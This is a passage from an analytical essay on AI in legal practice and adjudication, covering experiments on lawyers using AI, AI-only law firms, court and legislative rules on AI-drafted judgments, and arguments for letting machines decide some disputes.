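All of these duties rest on the assumption that lawyers improve the AI drafts they check. Most experiments have instead tested whether using AI improves lawyers' work, and those results have become better as the technology has advanced. In the first randomised trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), 59 law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

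In a later trial by Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues, 127 students each completed six tasks. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview (an early reasoning model from OpenAI) and two with Vincent AI (a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers). LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports better work with AI in four of the six tasks. Productivity rose by 38% to 140% in five of them, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). Students produced about as many hallucinations with Vincent AI as without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations.

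A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota casts doubt on the idea that checking always improves work. About 100 students worked through a sequence of tasks on one client's problem. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, those who used AI to pull the legal sources together did 50% to 70% better at that stage. They stayed ahead when everyone then wrote an analysis without AI, so using it had not made them lazy, at least over a few hours. In the last stage, everyone revised a memo with AI's help. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse because good students accepted changes they should have refused. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, had already found that how much GPT-4 helped students in law exams depended heavily on how good they were to begin with.

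To find out what the lawyer adds, an experiment needs a third group in which the AI works alone. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared AI tools working alone with lawyers working without AI, but it did not test lawyers using the tools, who are the people the professional rules are written for. The four AI tools scored 74% to 78% on 200 research questions, and the practising lawyers scored 69%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025). The lawyers did better in about a third of the question categories, particularly those that required reconciling conflicting authorities, as Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) notes.

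Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) did make the full comparison, using a court task, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When a company sues over a debt and the debtor never replies, a court can give judgment by default, but in California it should first check that the paperwork meets certain requirements. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real cases from Los Angeles, allowing at most ten minutes per case. Half the students saw an AI assistant's recommendations, with supporting passages quoted from the file. Law student annotators had already decided the correct answers by majority vote among three of them.

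| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On average across the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the AI alone about 93%, and students with AI about 94%. The one-point difference between the AI alone and students with AI was not statistically significant. The assisted students worked 25.9% faster than the unaided ones. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

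That is mildly encouraging for human review, but the conditions made review easier. The assistant quoted its evidence, so checking was quick, and the students had ten minutes for a task that takes court staff about four. But the students were beginners, and an experienced lawyer might have added more. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, and a better one would leave fewer mistakes to catch.

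Research outside law suggests how this could change. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54.

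Lawyers are probably still better than AI at long and complicated matters. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) cites an October 2026 evaluation in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter of demanding legal tasks. A full pass is a strict standard, and the figure does not show how many tasks a lawyer would have passed. Still, it supports a rule that lawyers should spend most of their checking time on complex work. For routine checks of dates and balances, the reason to involve a lawyer is now less to improve accuracy than to have someone to hold responsible.

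### Garfield AI

England has gone furthest in separating those two things. In spring 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. A garage whose customer has not paid a £500 bill could use it to send a demand and start a claim. New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) reported that the firm uses AI to draft claim forms, settlement letters and replies to the other side's documents, acts only for claimants, and charges £2 a letter.

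When the SRA announced the authorisation, it said that Garfield's system must get the client's approval before each step and cannot propose case law, which removes the best-known source of hallucinated citations. The firm also had to show how it would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest.

A named person answers for all of this. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Philip Young, a commercial litigator who co-founded the firm, as both its head of legal practice and its head of finance and administration. If a solicitor's time costs £200 an hour, a £2 fee pays for 36 seconds of it, so he can hardly be reading every letter with care. He must rely mostly on the design of the system and on checking samples. The client approves each letter but may know no law.

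So Garfield satisfies the rule that a lawyer must answer for the work, even though a lawyer does not judge each piece of it. This may be reasonable for a demand for an unpaid invoice. But a client who is told that "a solicitor is accountable" learns whom to blame, and much less about whether anyone with legal training looked at her case.

Since then the SRA has authorised a second technology-only firm. Its founder says in Legal Futures' *Generative AI a "systemic risk" to legal sector* (2026) that the danger lies in law firms' use of generative AI, which reverses the usual worry. He competes with those firms, so he is not neutral. Published error rates for both kinds of firm would settle the matter. Ho told Stanford HAI that "we know surprisingly little" about how well legal AI systems perform or what mistakes they make.

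### People who have no lawyer

Garfield needed a licence because English law reserves a short list of activities, including the conduct of litigation, for authorised people and firms. Anyone in England may give ordinary legal advice, and a chatbot may too. American states are stricter and generally forbid anyone without a licence to practise law, and many count advice tailored to a person's situation as practice. A company whose software tells a tenant exactly what to file therefore runs a legal risk unless it pays a lawyer to take responsibility for the advice, which is expensive.

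The objection to all these rules is that the people they burden get no benefit from them. A duty of competence protects clients, but not people who cannot afford a lawyer. About three-quarters of the 15 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one such person, according to Worledge and colleagues. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over a debt respond to the lawsuit. D'Amato's complaint about Weizenbaum applies to these people, since their alternative to a machine is usually no legal help.

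Zhang and colleagues model the choice between hiring a lawyer, handling the case yourself and giving up. To apply this to the £500 gearbox claim with invented numbers, suppose a lawyer gives the buyer an 80% chance of winning but charges £600. Hiring one would lose her £200 on average. Alone she has a 60% chance, worth £300, but she values the time and worry of drafting at £350, so she drops the claim. If AI cuts that figure to £140, suing is worth £160 to her and she goes ahead. The model assumes that AI doesn't change her chance of winning, which would be wrong if her claim cited imaginary cases.

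People seem to be making this choice already. For nearly two decades, between 9.5% and 12.1% of non-prisoner civil cases in the American federal courts involved someone without a lawyer, but in the 2025 fiscal year 16.8% did. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, with especially large rises in several kinds of case that need a lot of drafting. The rise is consistent with the spread of chatbots but does not prove that they caused it. The rules on lawyers' duties do not protect any of these people, and the Civil Justice Council has asked for guidance on their use of AI "as a matter of urgency".

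Lawyers reply that cheap help is worth having only if someone answers for it. When the SRA approved Garfield, Ian Jeffery, the Law Society's chief executive, welcomed the prospect of more affordable services but said that solicitors remain accountable "regardless of the technology used" (Gazette.ie, *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law*). A client of a regulated firm can complain to a regulator and, if the firm was negligent, claim on its insurance. DoNotPay, an American company, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one, and in 2025 the Federal Trade Commission made the company pay $193,000.

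Lawyers who serve poor clients also want limits. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in American public defence. The interviewees saw most promise in using AI to go through large volumes of digital evidence, and least in courtroom work and defence strategy. They also said that cost, restrictive office norms and worries about confidentiality limited the uses they did want.

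The reply works well against DoNotPay but less well against the objection itself. Knowing whom to sue has some value for a person who would otherwise have had a lawyer, but little for one who would otherwise have missed the deadline. Garfield is the profession's best evidence that the two aims are compatible. It lets a business chase a debt for £2 a letter, with a solicitor answerable for the result, but it acts only for claimants, so the recipient still has to find help elsewhere.

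## How courts and legislatures have written the rule

Garfield's solicitor is responsible for letters that he can hardly be reading carefully. A judge could likewise end up responsible for judgments she hasn't read carefully, and whether that is lawful depends on the rule that applies to her. Legislatures, courts and international bodies have written several such rules. Nearly all of them state that a human stays in charge, but they set different limits on what AI may do.

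To see the differences, suppose a court's AI system reads the file on the gearbox and drafts a judgment awarding the buyer £500. The judge spends ten minutes on the draft, finds it convincing and signs it unchanged. She never opens the messages between the buyer and the dealer.

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the weakest test. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The judgment against the dealer has legal effects, but a judge read it and could have changed it, so on an ordinary reading it was not "solely" automated. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that a token gesture by a human does not count as human involvement. Ten minutes on a short judgment is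 probably more than a token gesture, though a lawyer could dispute that.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made the judge's position less safe. Lawyers call the case SCHUFA, after a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

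The Court held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with poor scores. Where a score plays such a "determining role", the agency that produces it has already made an automated decision. Otherwise firms could get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The agency would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

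If the same reasoning applies to courts, the AI system made the decision when it produced the draft, before the judge signed it. Whether it applies is uncertain, because the Court was dealing with a private score, and its worry about missing explanations is weaker when the judge has a draft full of reasons. It would also have to be proved that the judge relied heavily on the draft. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court of Justice relied on the German court's description for its finding about the lenders' reliance on the score. Evidence that a judge spent only ten minutes on one judgment would prove little. A record showing that she had signed 197 of her last 200 drafts unchanged would be better evidence, but it could also mean that the drafts were good.

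Article 22 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. According to the Court, those safeguards include at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own side and to challenge the result. Under data protection law, a parliament could therefore use the last exception to let a machine decide small claims, as long as the loser could ask for a human afterwards. The right to a fair trial might still prevent this.

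### AI as the "determinative" basis

The Supreme Court of the Philippines chose stricter wording in a framework adopted on 18 February 2026. Batapa-Sigue (2026) explains in *Leading Innovation from the Bench* that AI output may never be the "sole, primary, or determinative basis" of a court's decision, and that judges must form their legal reasoning and conclusions independently. Olegario reports in *Supreme Court Sets Governance Framework for Responsible Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence* that a circular implementing the framework took effect on 11 March.

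The ten-minute judge breaks this rule. She could say that the draft was not her sole basis because she thought about it before signing, but it is hard to name anything that mattered more. She also did not form her reasoning independently, because she read the machine's reasoning and agreed with it.

In a variation on this case, the judge hears both parties in the morning and concludes that the dealer gave no warning. She works out why the buyer should win, tells the system to write that up, and spends ten minutes checking the result. She has probably complied, because she had made the decision and worked out her reasons before the draft existed. Yet the judgment she signs could be word for word the same as one that would have broken the rule. The Philippine test addresses what worries people about AI in court more directly than "solely" does, but a breach is much harder to prove, because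 it depends on what the judge had decided before she saw the draft.

The framework's disclosure rules help a little. A judge who uses AI must name the tool and its version, state what she used it for and how far she relied on it, describe the human oversight, and keep the output in case anyone inquires. The dealer would learn that AI had played a part, and an investigator could compare the saved draft with the judgment. If they matched exactly, the investigator would know that the judge had changed nothing, but couldn't tell from that whether the system had made the decision or only written up hers. The account of how far she relied on the tool is also her own.

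One easily enforced rule in the framework is that judges may use only AI tools that the full Supreme Court has authorised. A judge who pasted a case file into an ordinary chatbot would break this rule, however carefully she read the answer. Batapa-Sigue sees this central control as a way to stop every court office from running its own experiments. A column in the Daily Tribune (2026) lists the framework's examples of permitted help with court documents, which include transcription, translation, research, summaries and proofreading. Writing the reasons for a judgment is not among them, though they are only examples.

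### India's draft

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would combine several tests, but they are still a draft. The court's AI Committee published them on 3 June and extended the deadline for comments to 15 July, and there is no sign that anyone has adopted them since. If adopted, they would not take effect everywhere at once, because the Chief Justice of India would choose the starting date for the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would choose one for that court and those below it.

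The draft reserves to judges the "ultimate authority to determine matters of law, fact and justice" and limits AI to "an assistive capacity". It forbids courts to reach any judgment, order or finding through an algorithm alone or "solely" on the basis of AI output. The ten-minute judge passes that test, as she probably would under Article 22. But another clause allows AI output on adjudication or sentencing only as advice, subject to "independent judicial evaluation". She probably fails that requirement, because reading a persuasive draft without opening the file hardly looks independent.

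A third provision requires court officers to take reasonable care to verify AI output before they use it, but lets the responsible officer dispense with verification if she records her reasons in writing. A separate exemption covers reliable tools for administrative work, which suggests that this general waiver also applies to other work. Even so, an overworked judge probably could not use it to skip checking citations, because the draft defines human involvement in adjudication to include verification, and nobody may relax that requirement. The committee could remove the doubt by limiting the waiver to administrative tasks.

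The Indian draft is strictest on predictions about people. It bans "risk scoring", which means using AI to score or categorise people by how likely they are to do something, such as commit another crime or fail to appear in court. The ban covers bail decisions and assessments of whether a party or witness is credible, and no chief justice may relax it. The Philippine framework treats predictive AI as high-risk, while the EU's AI Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime only if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. A separate provision in the Indian draft bans predicting the outcome of disputes, which would exclude D'Amato's equation.

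Under the draft regulations, an Indian judge could take a machine's draft judgment as advice but could not even look at a bail score. One possible defence of this difference is that a judge can compare the reasoning in a draft judgment with the evidence, whereas a score of seven out of ten gives her almost nothing to check. The regulations do not include this explanation, and it works only if she actually makes the comparison.

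In other respects the draft encourages the use of AI. Courts would have to look for opportunities to use it, with a presumption in favour of "responsible adoption", and anyone who refused permission for a tool would have to give written reasons. The Supreme Court's backlog helps explain this: it had over 93,000 pending matters in March 2026, according to a commentary published by Chambers. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* lists "drafting assistance" among the permitted uses, but the draft's own list mentions only notices, summonses and standard forms. A system that writes judgments would therefore seem to need specific written approval.

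### No AI role in the outcome

Some courts and tribunals have avoided the question of how much AI involvement is acceptable by keeping AI out of the decision altogether. The High Court of Kerala, in southern India, forbids judges to draft judgments with generative AI, according to Chambers. The Canada Industrial Relations Board's *Policy Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Board* (2026) says that its members do not use automated tools or generative AI to render their decisions. The Texas State Office of Administrative Hearings, which hears disputes with state agencies, goes further in its *Use of AI disclosure*, which rules out AI in "the analysis or decision-making" of any case and commits the office to evaluating evidence and credibility through human judgment alone.

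Under a rule like Kerala's, a judge is in breach as soon as she asks the system for a draft, however carefully she reads. The software's records would show what she asked for, so nobody has to guess what she was thinking. The drawback is that a judge who has already reached her own decision cannot have a machine write it up, even if that would free an afternoon for another case.

The wording still leaves room for interpretation. A member of the Canadian board who uses AI to find precedents could say she is researching, not "rendering" a decision. That is harder to argue under the Texas wording, since choosing the relevant precedents is arguably part of the analysis. Even in Texas, a hearing judge who uses an ordinary legal database may be relying on AI to rank the results without thinking of it as AI.

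### The EU AI Act regulates the tool

The EU's AI Act works differently, because it regulates AI systems and the organisations that build and use them. *Recital 61*, its best-known passage on courts, allows AI to support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital is part of the preamble, so it helps courts interpret the articles but does not itself impose a duty. No article flatly forbids a court to let a machine decide a case. Instead, the Act requires measures such as human oversight and safeguards against automation bias from the makers and users of high-risk systems, including systems that help judges research or apply the law.

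Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints it. To qualify, a system must do one of a few limited jobs, such as a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, or preparing for an assessment. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples, which can be fitted to the gearbox case:

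| What the tool does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts the judgment, even in a small claim | Yes |
| Reads the facts and suggests which precedents apply, and how | Yes |
| Recommends whether the court should admit the claim | Yes |
| Classifies the claim as a contract dispute | No, exempt |
| Checks the judge's own draft for facts she has not addressed | No, exempt |
| Corrects the style of her judgment | No, exempt |
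| Builds a timeline from the evidence | No, outside the category |
| Transcribes the hearing | No, outside the category |

The European Commission considers a system that drafts small-claims decisions too close to the decision to qualify for any exemption, even though the sums are small. A developer also cannot gain an exemption by splitting a product into modules. If one module extracts facts, another finds similar cases and a third suggests text for the judgment, the Commission assesses them together, although the first alone could be exempt.

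The Commission's treatment of timelines is more doubtful. It leaves timeline tools out of the high-risk category because they organise the evidence without evaluating it. But a timeline, like a summary, can leave out the dealer's text about the noise in third gear. The Commission classifies tools by what their makers intend them to do, which a regulator can establish in advance, though it can't predict which omission will mislead a judge.

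An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to systems of this kind from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Even then, the Act will set no minimum time for reading a draft. A court will have to assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority, and the maker will have to design the system so that that person can understand its limits and override it. Even if both meet these duties, a judge who signs a draft after ten minutes could be using the system badly.

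### Which rules bind, and what follows a breach

Three international or national bodies have published non-binding guidance. The most detailed comes from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, which covers many countries outside the EU. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) advise judges not to delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to AI, and to review its output "thoroughly" before using it. On any natural reading, the ten-minute judge does not follow that advice. The guidelines would still let AI propose drafts in highly standardised cases, after earlier tests had gone well. They advise limiting pilots to matters such as small claims in which all the evidence is in documents. The gearbox claim would not qualify, because it depends on what the dealer said.

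CEPEJ also says that judges should be free to refuse AI suggestions altogether and should never have to justify departing from one. If a judge had to write reasons only when she disagreed with the AI, agreeing would always be easier on a busy day. The other texts mostly don't address this pressure. CEPEJ is also more cautious than India's committee about adopting the technology, and recommends generative AI only where other solutions would be ineffective or inefficient.

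The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the conduct of federally appointed judges, published guidelines in 2024. Under them, a judge may take help from a computer program, as she may from a law clerk, but may not delegate her decision to either, however capable it is. The comparison is useful, although judges have never agreed on how much of a judgment a clerk may write. A judge who spends only ten minutes on a draft has probably delegated her decision, but she could reply that she considered the draft and adopted it as her own. A similar argument about delegation has reached a Quebec court in an arbitration case. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts in 2025 with 15 principles, including human oversight. The Philippine framework lists these guidelines among the international texts its Supreme Court may adapt, so advice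 can become binding once a court adopts it.

| Text | Does it bind? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, in the EU | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, but regulators may not supervise courts acting judicially |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; each country decides whether public bodies pay them |
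| Philippine framework | Yes | Penalties under existing law and ethics codes |
| India's draft | Not yet | Suspension of the AI system; a court may make "appropriate orders" for a party who suffers harm |
| Kerala's policy | Yes, for the state's lower courts | Possible disciplinary action |
| CEPEJ, Canadian Judicial Council and UNESCO guidelines | No | None of their own |

A register kept by the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia lists the Philippine *Governance Framework on the Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence* as mandatory and in force. Under the framework, as the Daily Tribune column explains, judges and other users cannot cite their use of AI as an excuse or as grounds for a lower penalty.

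Most of these sanctions would do little for the dealer. A fine goes to the state, and suspending the system protects future litigants. Neither Article 22 nor the Indian draft automatically sets the judgment aside. Under the draft, a party harmed by a prohibited use of AI would be in the awkward position of having to apply to the court that used it.

Courts can punish bad uses of AI without any special rule. In February 2026, before India had even a draft rule, its Supreme Court dealt with a trial court that had relied on precedents invented by AI. Chambers reports that the judges called this "misconduct" rather than a mere error in decision-making. Unlike invented precedents, a judge's lack of thought usually leaves no evidence. On an ordinary appeal, the dealer would probably do better to show that the judgment ignores his message about third gear than to prove that the judge read it for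 only ten minutes.

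## The case for letting machines decide some disputes

Because the rules reserve decisions for human judges, the car buyer has to wait for one. Small claims in England and Wales that went to trial in early 2025 took about 50 weeks on average to get there, according to Ministry of Justice figures. Some judges and lawyers, including Sir Geoffrey Vos, think she should be able to choose to have a machine decide her case instead. Vos was Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, until he retired on 30 October 2026.

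### More disputes than judges can hear

India's courts had more than 50 million pending cases in 2025, or over 2,000 for each of the country's roughly 21,000 judges. In England and Wales, the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, had a backlog of nearly 80,000 cases that autumn. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) cites an estimate that American state courts handle 100 million cases a year. Many disputes never reach a court. *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026) estimated that 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute each year, counting quarrels with a utility company or over an eBay purchase.

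Machine judges would clear only part of this backlog. About three-quarters of the cases pending in India's trial courts are criminal, and few people propose letting a machine try a contested criminal charge. Many others are stuck because a lawyer or a witness has not turned up, and a faster judge would not solve that. English small claims are a better fit, since much of the 50 weeks is spent waiting for a judge to have an hour or two free.

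AI is also adding to the queue by drafting claims for people who could not have afforded a lawyer. Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, reported that judges were struggling to cope with such claims. Sir Colin Birss, who has since succeeded Vos, suggested a strict page limit. That would be a far smaller reform than a machine judge, but it would only save reading time.

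### How Vos's position developed

In a lecture in November 2024, Vos said that people would never accept machines making the most human and emotional decisions about their lives. At Durham University six months later, Vos (2025) called this perhaps too unequivocal. Others had persuaded him that some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of decisions about child custody or the end of a life. He recalled a school debate about speed cameras in which the prevailing view was that the public would never put up with them.

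His main example at Durham was a person claiming damages for an injury. English judges assess such damages largely by looking at earlier awards. He suggested that the claimant might prefer to have an AI system set the figure rather than wait two years for a similar or even identical one from a judge, especially if she could appeal to a human.

In February 2026, Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, gave the fullest version of his argument. It runs roughly as follows:

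1. People now expect justice for everyone, whereas the courts of 1873 served mainly those who could pay.
2. No state can spend as much on each small dispute as on a large one, and most people accept rougher justice over £50 than over millions.
3. AI will decide cases at least as reliably as people do, and far more cheaply and quickly.
4. If a judge has to check everything the machine does, much of the saving disappears.
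5. So the law should consider letting people agree to have a machine decide, at least in minor disputes.

The third premise, which matters most, is a forecast. In Edinburgh that April, Vos predicted that dedicated programs would decide "many routine cases as reliably as human judges". But in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, given in Sydney in August, Vos (2026) conceded that most countries had not yet built such programs or tested them for reliability and bias. Researchers have begun to compare general-purpose models with judges. The fourth premise reflects Vos's worry that a judge who receives machine recommendations in bulk will end up approving them.

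Vos became firmer about consent as he became more certain that machines would decide cases. In Edinburgh he said that people should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open", and only after a careful debate and new legislation. In Sydney he said it was essential to the rule of law to resist machine decisions that the parties have not agreed to. The first candidates he named there for machine decision were damages for injuries and the valuation of shares when a minority shareholder falls out with a company. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, saw less of an obstacle to machine decisions in arbitration, because the parties can already choose their own procedure.

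An appeal to a human judge is less clearly one of his conditions. He often mentions it as a safeguard, but in Sydney he left open whether the law should keep one in every case.

Vos would have people decide final appeals about basic rights and the development of legal principles, because a court is the last resort. A government can use AI to calculate someone's pension because that person can challenge the result in court, but after the final court they have nowhere else to go. Even here, Vos made an exception for people who have accepted another method in advance. So he now rules out imposing a machine's final decision on someone who has not agreed to it, and no longer has a fixed list of subjects that machines must never decide.

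The last-resort argument is a good reason to have a human at the end of the process, but a weak reason to have one at the beginning. Vos himself said at Durham that if a human judge hears appeals, many people will ask why machines should not make the routine decisions first.

### Volokh's competition for judges

Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, went much further than Vos. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argued that AI could in principle serve even on the US Supreme Court. His first premise is that we should assess a judge by her opinions, however they were produced. His second is that a fair competition could show that a program writes opinions at least as good as those of the judges it would replace. He concludes that if a program wins, we should accept it as a judge, provided it is cheap and secure against hacking. His argument answers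 the British judge who objected that a predictive system does not reason in the way a judgment requires. Volokh would reply that the parties need a sound judgment and have never been able to inspect a human judge's mental processes either.

He calls the competition the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten ordinary judges would each decide the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing which came from the program. The program would only have to match the average human judge to pass, just as a self-driving car only has to match an ordinary driver.

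The panel would ask whether each opinion had persuaded them. Volokh chose persuasion because lawyers disagree about which answers are correct, and a reader who is truly persuaded by an opinion believes that it is correct. He would build the machine on the same principle. Let R be the set of possible results in a case, M(r) the most persuasive opinion the program can write for result r, and P(o) how persuasive an opinion o is to the panel. The program then chooses

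the r in R for which P(M(r)) is greatest.

In the gearbox case, the machine would write the best opinion it could for each result and score each opinion. Suppose it gives 0.7 to the opinion awarding the buyer £500, 0.8 to the one awarding £350 because the garage put new parts into an old car, and 0.4 to the one in favour of the dealer. It would then award £350, because that opinion scored highest.

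Disputed facts need a different test, because a persuasive account of what the dealer said may still be false. Volokh would show the contestants recordings of witnesses in cases where the organisers already know the truth, and count how often each contestant gets the facts right.

Volokh calls the next step the AI Promotion. A law firm checks a junior lawyer's drafts until it trusts her, then makes her a partner and mostly stops checking. If judges almost never need to correct an AI system's drafts, he argues, the court should promote it too. Continued checking would take time and let the judge's own prejudices influence decisions again, such as a soft spot for a charming litigant or for a lawyer who gave money to her election campaign. If a judge signed 197 of 200 drafts unchanged, that would therefore count in favour of promotion, though Volokh would also require the system to pass the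 blind competition. He accepts that American constitutions would have to change first.

Persuasion is the weakest part of the scheme. At Durham, Vos said that experiments had already shown machines giving equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions. If a program can do that in the gearbox case, its scores for the buyer and the dealer will be almost equal, and quirks of wording may decide who gets the money. Volokh relies on retired judges to resist clever rhetoric, and they probably would resist some of it. But unless they also read the whole file, they could admire an opinion that leaves out the dealer's message about third gear.

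The competition would also need to be much bigger, because a program that persuades the panel 80% of the time still has about a 38% chance of scoring nine or ten out of ten. And an average can hide a pattern in the errors. Suppose human judges and a program each get 1,000 of 10,000 claims wrong, but the judges' mistakes are scattered while nearly all of the program's affect people who write poor English. The two would tie in Volokh's test. A court could check for such patterns separately, though, and could correct a program more easily than several hundred judges.

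### Automating appeals and removing legal uncertainty

Adam Unikowsky is an American lawyer who argues cases in the Supreme Court. In June 2024 he gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, the briefs in the cases the Court had decided that term. It reached the same result as the Court in 27 of 37, and in the others he often found the model more persuasive. According to Best of AI's *In AI we trust part II*, a summary of his essay, he concluded that AI could decide complex cases at least 5,000 times faster than people and do the work as well or better.

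His findings suggest a simple argument for automating appeals. Appeal judges work mainly from documents, which a model can also read. If the model also writes opinions that are at least as good, and does so in minutes, using it saves a court a great deal of time without reducing quality. The score of 27 out of 37 is poor evidence for this, because the Supreme Court overturns the lower court in roughly 70% of its cases and a program that always answered "reverse" would have done about as well. Unikowsky's assessment of the reasoning is better evidence, but he was only one reader and he knew which opinions came from the machine.

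Unikowsky later tested AI as an advocate. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how he gave Claude Opus 4 the papers from a case he had argued himself and had it answer the justices' real questions. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be "an above-average Supreme Court advocate", although the audio needed substantial editing. When he was back before the Court in March 2026, Justice Samuel Alito asked him whether it should get Claude to decide the case. Unikowsky had a case to win, so he could hardly have said yes. He said he would adhere to the "wise judgment" of the Court, according to 1001rss' *Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito jokes about letting Claude AI decide*.

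Kieffaber (2026) addresses textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute as written. He imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state language model, "Judge.AI", applies them. In this scenario AI reads legal texts far better than the typical federal judge, so he argues that a sincere textualist must prefer the machine. Citizens could also ask it in advance how it would rule on something they were considering. The car dealer could find out before the sale whether muttering about the gearbox as a lorry goes past counts as pointing out a defect. For Holmes's "bad man", the prophecy of what the court will do would then be the same as the judgment. But the argument applies only to textualists, and Kieffaber expects most of them to reject his conclusion, which he thinks would show that they were never textualists. Other readers may see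 the muttered warning as a reason to want a judge who considers the rule's purpose.

Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, has a different goal, which he calls the "legal singularity". He introduced the idea in 2016 and developed it with Abdi Aidid in a 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*. He assumes that much legal uncertainty comes from a lack of information about how the law applies to particular facts, and he expects more data and better methods of prediction to supply that information. He concludes that the law will eventually be clear for almost any set of agreed facts, so people will seldom need to argue about anything except what happened. Courts would then have less to decide, whether their judges were humans or machines.

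This is close to D'Amato's assumption that law is fully determinable, but D'Amato made it for the sake of argument and Alarie offers it as a prediction. Alarie also co-founded Blue J, which sells AI tools for tax law. His idea is most plausible in that field because the rules are detailed and the facts are often documented. It is less plausible for words like "satisfactory". Data on 10,000 cases about old gearboxes would show what judges have usually decided, but a buyer who thinks judges have been too kind to dealers is arguing about what the standard should be, and more data of the same kind won't settle that.

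### What machines decide today

Estonia's "robot judge", the best-known example of a machine judge, never existed. In 2019 *Wired* reported that the country's Ministry of Justice wanted one for claims under €7,000, and lawyers around the world repeated the story. The ministry corrected it in 2022, saying that Estonia had no such project and had never intended to start one, though it was looking for ways to automate procedural steps, for example in the procedure for undisputed debts.

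Vos's favourite example is eBay's existing system for resolving disputes between its users. In Sydney, he said that it resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them with no human involvement, and he took this as a sign that people happily accept machine decisions. The figures come from the company, and Vos said in Sydney that the process takes 24 hours but at the Old Bailey that it takes 48. More importantly, a buyer who loses on eBay can still sue the seller, so eBay's decision is not final in the way that worries Vos. eBay's success is also weak evidence of how a machine would handle the gearbox claim, which depends on an unrecorded conversation, whereas many eBay disputes depend on photographs or a courier's tracking record.

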